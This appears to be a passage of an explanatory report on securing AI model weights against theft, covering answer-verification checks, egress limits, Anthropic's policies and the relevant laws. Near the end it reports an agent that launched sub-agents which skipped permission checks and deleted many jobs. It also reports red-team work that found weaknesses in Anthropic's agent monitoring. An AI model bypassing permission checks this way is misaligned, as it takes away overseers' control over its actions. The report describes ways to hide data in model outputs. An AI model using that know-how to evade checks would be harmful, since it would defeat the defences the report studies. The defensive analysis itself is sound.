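A company can also check its model's answers for hidden data. Simple filters detect long strings of numbers, or text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a thief can evade both by hiding the data in natural prose. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose rerunning some requests on a trusted machine to check whether the model would have written those answers.

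One defence is designed for a case where an intruder controls the server running the model and can change any answer, while an accomplice outside chooses the questions. A trusted system records every question and answer, along with the seed, a number the software uses to generate its random choices while writing. A verification server given the same weights, question and seed should produce almost the same answer.

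Suppose the model gives "cat" a 50% chance of being the next word, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%, and the seed produces the random number 0.62. The software adds up the chances in order until the total passes 0.62, which happens at "dog". If the customer got "fox", someone may have tampered with the answer.

The match isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how much other work they are doing. If the random number had been 0.7999, at the border between "dog" and "fox", a rounding difference could have changed the word even with no thief involved. The verification server has to accept either word in such cases, so a thief can use the choice to send one bit of stolen data. About 2% of tokens were borderline in the researchers' experiments. With two options for each of those, a thief can send 0.02 bits per token on average instead of 16.6.

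Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the verification server already has the full text and can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could send less than 0.5% of the data that unchecked answers could carry. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

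The paper gives two false-alarm rates, under 1% in its summary and 0.01% in the main text. Even at 0.01%, checking a trillion tokens would wrongly flag 100 million. Staff couldn't investigate each one, so they would have to look for patterns, such as one server or customer with far more flagged tokens than the rest.

The 200-fold slowdown is less certain to hold against a real thief. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because it treats every token the check would accept as usable for hiding data, and real methods would probably hide less. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, and they leave open the possibility that a thief could search for prompts that produce many borderline tokens. Compression would also help the thief. If the terabyte consists of 16-bit weights and the thief can shrink them by a factor of 14, the theft would take about two weeks instead of 200 days.

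The guarantee also depends on several things that the researchers assume:

- The intruder has no other way out, such as a physical theft or a signal hidden in the timing of messages.
- Nobody can alter the log or send answers that bypass it.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the company will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds. Otherwise, they could try about a thousand seeds for each answer until an honest one happened to encode the next 10 bits of the weights.
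- The verification server is secure.

The last assumption is awkward because the verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to attack. But this server is easier to protect than one that deals with customers, since it can run slower, simpler software and has to send out little more than a verdict on each answer.

Checking a model's answers after they have been sent can't recover any stolen data they contained, so this works best alongside a limit on outgoing data that makes theft slow enough to interrupt. A company could instead hold each answer until it has been checked, but it would then have to check every one and make customers wait.

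### The limits RAND recommends

RAND's limits on outgoing data are far below what a popular service sends. At SL4, RAND would cap the data leaving each year at 5% of the size of the weights and enforce the cap in hardware. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year. If the cap covered answers to customers, a service sending 1 TB of text a day would reach it in 72 minutes.

At SL5, RAND would allow 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network. Because this limit is fixed, it protects large models better than small ones. Stealing a 12 TB model at that rate would take 20 years, but stealing a 1 TB model would take 20 months. If a thief can shrink the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises companies to assume, stealing the smaller model would take only two months. The SL4 rule would then be stricter, since the same theft would take two years under it. A company aiming for SL5 should apply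 whichever limit is lower.

To prevent an intruder from tampering with the limit, Greenblatt suggests using an outgoing cable that physically cannot carry the weights quickly, and splitting its optical signal so that several independent devices can count the data. Counting bytes is simple, so a company could build the counters from scratch and avoid most of the software that attackers know how to exploit.

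### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls in May 2025, describing them as the most unusual of its new security measures. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In a report published with the announcement, Anthropic says it eventually expects to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very hard to take the weights before being detected. It also describes the controls as a step towards moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, if necessary.

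To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. Early on, this work also helped it detect and respond to other attacks.

By February 2026, Anthropic had added rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its protected area. These rules block a route that a limit on internet traffic can miss. A thief might copy the weights over the cloud provider's fast internal network to another account with the same provider, then download them from there at their own pace.

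Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to allow each connection a program needs. This limits where data can go, while a bandwidth limit restricts how much can go there. The default block wouldn't stop a thief who hides weights in customers' answers, because the company allows that connection. None of these accounts gives the actual rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

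### Whether limits get in the way

The main objection to strict limits is that demand isn't steady. A service that averages 1 TB a day might need several times its usual rate for an hour after a new release, and customers would see delays or errors if the limit blocked the extra traffic. But a limit high enough for the busiest hour leaves a lot of spare capacity at night that a thief could use.

Rinberg suggests a token bucket, in which each "token" is a permit to send data. Tokens build up at a steady rate, and each message uses some of them. The service can save tokens for a short burst, but it can't exceed its total for the day. This solves most of the problem with brief peaks in demand. It doesn't help when demand grows for weeks, and someone then has to decide whether to raise the limit.

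A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that one day is a misleading estimate of how long the theft would take, because the thief would need the company's entire capacity. Every request to OpenAI would fail for 24 hours, and somebody would surely notice. By this argument, the risk depends on the spare capacity under the limit and how long an obvious attack can continue. Rinberg agreed that a thief was unlikely to take over all the traffic, and noted that with a tenth of it the theft would take ten times as long. But he defended the worst-case figure because it doesn't require guessing what the thief will do.

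Both are right, but about different kinds of thief. A thief who floods the link causes failures, which give the company more warning than the calculation suggests. A thief who hides weights in answers that still look useful could keep going for longer, because this doesn't cause failures.

Stealing model weights in small pieces across many customer sessions makes the theft harder to notice. In a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader imagined hiding 128 bytes in each session. At 10 million sessions a month, stealing a 0.64 TB model would take more than 40 years, but at a billion a month it would take less than six months. The thief would also need a way to read the answers, which is hard when they go to strangers' sessions.

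Limits on outgoing data probably cause more trouble inside a company than for its customers. Engineers have legitimate reasons to move whole models, such as opening a new data centre or releasing a new version, and on the network these transfers look the same as theft. If staff can lift the limit for an approved transfer, an intruder will try to get the same approval. Carrying encrypted disks between sites avoids the need to lift the limit, but it takes more work and more time.

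Egress limits are still reasonable, because a company gives up little by blocking unneeded connections and capping the rest slightly above normal demand. It can lower the cap as it gets better at compressing answers. RAND's SL4 limit is practical for research machines and stored copies, but a company that wants to serve millions of people can't apply it to the answers it sends them.

### Thefts that a limit can't stop

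Limiting network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Greenblatt accepts this and would also secure the building with one entrance, thick walls, and searches of everyone who leaves. He lists drilling through a wall and hiding a small robot during construction among the remaining threats. Forcing a thief to try such things would still be a large improvement, since an attacker on another continent can't do them remotely.

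A patient thief can stay under any limit above zero. A thief who takes 5% of a 1 TB model's data each year needs 20 years to copy all of it, but only two years if a tenth of the data is enough. Any dangerous abilities the model has will still work after two years.

A limit also protects only the copies behind it. A forgotten checkpoint on a research machine, or a copy at a customer's office, may have no limit. If a company runs the same model at 20 sites and lets 5% of the weights leave each one every year, a thief with access to all of them could collect the whole model in a year. The company therefore has to set one limit for all its sites combined.

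A limit on outgoing data also fails to protect small secrets other than decryption keys. Rinberg gives the example of a company that runs a public model with its own private add-on, which holds the results of further training. With a limit of 1 GB a day, stealing a 100 MB add-on would take 2.4 hours.

Greenblatt notes that an intruder who controls the servers could leave the weights in place, run the model there without the company's monitoring, and send out only the results. He thinks this would probably be much less harmful than losing the weights, though it could still cause serious trouble. The company could end it by regaining control of its machines, but until then the intruder could use the model on hardware the company is paying for.

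## What companies and governments require

US and EU laws don't set numerical limits like RAND's on staff access or outgoing data. AI companies decide which attackers to defend their weights against. Many publish that decision in a safety framework, which describes the tests and protections they plan to introduce as their models become more capable. The number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

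### Which attackers companies plan for

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant to stop most attackers that don't work for a state, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The goal excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". This is a weaker goal than RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders as well as crime syndicates.

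Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capability but doesn't use RAND's levels. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its most important model information.

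Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a promise a company made in 2025 may no longer apply.

Anthropic's February report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights. They deal with the three main exposures very unevenly:

| Exposure | Controls Anthropic lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted weights in use | None specifically for weights in memory | Whether it uses confidential computing |
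| Staff access | Approval by a second employee, approved devices only, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | How many people can get access |
| Outside connections | Egress limits, separated networks, no copying to outside cloud storage | The actual limits |

Anthropic doesn't publish all its controls, so it may already protect weights in memory. But it seems not to be close to using confidential computing fully. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research. In April it chose two other projects, one on isolated networks and one on checking which weights produced an answer.

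In 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, though this was a research goal rather than a promise. To address the risks from staff access and internet-connected systems, it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories and has tightened its research environments. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, which implies stricter rules, such as SL3's ban on direct read access to weights. But its framework calls for only rough alignment with each level, so the company could leave out some of RAND's measures.

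### How Anthropic excluded some insiders

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. It said it had added more than 100 security controls against six kinds of attack, including infected laptops, compromised suppliers and break-ins at its offices. It described only some of the controls, and their number is a poor measure of their strength, because a rule about office visitors and a cap on outgoing data could each count as one control. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security, and the actual figure was 5.2%.

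On May 14, about a week before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

The footnote defines sophistication by access to systems that process weights rather than by skill. A highly skilled hacker in the sales department would therefore count as a "basic" insider, and an engineer who can request access would count as sophisticated even if careless. The promised protection covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones, who have a much easier route to the weights.

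In its list of past revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. ASL-3 was meant mainly to prevent people with basic scientific training from using a model to make weapons. Anthropic worried that large numbers of people might get access to a model without safeguards. It thought theft was a less likely cause than a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. It also considered the risk from models that automate AI research, but expected the harm to come from sabotage by the models inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

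This argument covers the employees who might steal the weights but leaves out the people who might use a stolen copy. If one employee posted the weights online, as someone did with Meta's first Llama model, any company with enough chips could run the copy and sell access to it.

### The dispute about cloud companies

In November 2025, a critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres. If a cloud company's executives approved a theft, its espionage team could get physical access to the servers and probably extract the weights. The critic thought the policy's exception for insiders covered only Anthropic's staff. If it also covered cloud companies' executives and staff, the policy would not promise protection against many people with a good opportunity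 to steal the weights.

One Anthropic employee replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in the cloud. Another first said that the May change put the scenario outside the policy, but later explained that "sophisticated insiders" was meant to cover people with authorised access to the weights. By that reading, the policy does promise protection against a cloud technician who can reach the servers but isn't authorised to access the weights. This second employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such people, but hadn't seen all the details and couldn't explain why the footnote referred to access to systems.

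Others defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. They also argued that such a theft would be a serious crime and could do the company lasting damage. The critic agreed that theft was unlikely, estimating a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic's main concern was whether Anthropic's written commitments mean anything.

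The critic was right that "access to systems that process model weights" is unclear, since it could easily describe cloud staff who have never had permission to read the weights. But that doesn't show that those staff could steal them. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic required partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders and regular break-in tests. An outsider would need to see the results of those tests to know who was right about the security.

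### What later versions changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models. The new version still excluded sophisticated insiders and still defined them by their access to systems, so it didn't settle the dispute about cloud staff.

Anthropic changed its reason for the exclusion. In 2025, it said that the risks didn't justify protection against these insiders. In its February 2026 report, it said that stopping them, or states with new methods of attack, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This explanation is more candid because it admits a weakness. Both groups were still excluded that summer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic also said that no frontier AI company could yet stop them.

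The current policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a higher standard, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it adds that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe, which would require controls on everyone, including the chief executive.

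Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this standard alone. It argues that if careful companies stopped to improve their protections, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI develops. This argument partly applies to weight security, since a thief needs only one poorly guarded model with similar abilities, but it is weaker when one company is well ahead, because its weights are then the ones most worth stealing. Under the policy, if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a model able to automate AI research, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained.

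In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to meet its main goal for strengthening its systems against theft and tampering by July 1, 2027, but promises only to achieve "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. The models could therefore arrive several months before the improved security.

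Progress on isolated networks has been faster than Anthropic expected. In May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes lacked matching physical security, and Anthropic published no figures for the slowdown.

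### What laws and agreements require

A law can require companies to protect their weights, to disclose how they do it, or both. Disclosure helps outsiders compare companies, but a company with weak protection can meet a disclosure requirement by describing that protection accurately.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they plan for, including insiders, and protect the weights against those attackers.

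The code recommends measures for all three exposures, including confidential computing, strict limits on who can access the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives, so a company that signs the code doesn't necessarily use confidential computing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for an imaginary AI company, based mainly on this chapter.

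California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first US law to make large AI developers publish how they prevent risks to the public. Developers must publish plans that explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They must follow these plans, but the law sets no minimum level of security, so a weak plan can still be legal. Anthropic has published a compliance framework that covers weight protection.

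SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. That is a poor test for theft, because the harm might come years later, or the company might never be able to trace it to the stolen copy. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for new legislation would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt (Anthropic, 2026). It would also require companies to have security programmes and submit to independent evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

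Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. This gap will probably affect how closely the auditors look at weights.

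| Rule or proposal | Protection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | "Adequate" cybersecurity, with recommended measures | Mostly to the regulator |
| SB 53 | Whatever the company's own plan promises | Public, with some redactions |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with standards still to come | To outside auditors |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | A security programme | Regular risk reports and independent evaluation |

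*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This made the laws practical, because they require documents that leading companies already know how to write. It may also explain why the laws give companies so much freedom to choose which attackers they plan for.

### What outsiders can check

An outsider can read a company's policy, compare it with earlier versions and see which attackers it excludes. That is how critics found the changed footnote. But an outsider can't see whether staff follow the rules, how many exceptions managers have approved, or whether a skilled attacker could get past the controls.

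Security certificates help a little. Anthropic has several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 confirms that the company has an organised process for managing security risks. A company could pass both and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, because neither requires it to withstand any particular attacker.

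Anthropic has also hired outside experts to audit its early plans for ASL-3 and to try to break into its systems. It said the audits produced important suggestions, but it didn't publish the results. No AI company seems to have published an independent test showing how far a skilled team got towards stealing its weights.

METR's work on other risks shows how much an outside reviewer can add. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

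METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company's weight security could also be weaker than its published evidence suggests without the public being able to know.

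Anthropic's policy doesn't yet require an outsider to review its weight security. A full external review is compulsory only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any other time. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. About once a year, the company also has an outsider check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures work.

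AI companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker could use a list of exceptions to the approval rules to choose which accounts to target, and a thief who knew the exact egress limit could more easily stay below it. In its August report, Anthropic listed the same ten weight controls as in February but redacted caveats about six of them. The commentator notes that the report doesn't identify which six. Anthropic also keeps some information from its own staff. Before July, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete risk report. Since then, Anthropic has only had to share it with at least 200 employees. This reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people able to notice a false or outdated claim.

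Supporters of outside checks argue that companies sometimes don't know about their own failures. In one incident in the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem because of the deletions, and an agent that had copied files instead might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its automatic monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

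A company can keep the workings of its defences secret while the results of tests on them are published. An auditor could see everything in private, then publish the date of the test, the kind of attacker it imitated and whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the auditor could wait for the company to fix the flaw before announcing the result. The company would have to give up control over the verdict, and the auditor would need to be independent enough to publish a bad one.

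Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get. By December 15, 2026, it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such work, including how to pay evaluators and protect their independence. To test weight security directly, evaluators could put a dummy file the size of a real model on a protected server and have a skilled team try to steal it. Anthropic may already have suitable files, since it announced plans in October 2024 to use fake weights as bait for intruders (Anthropic, 2026).
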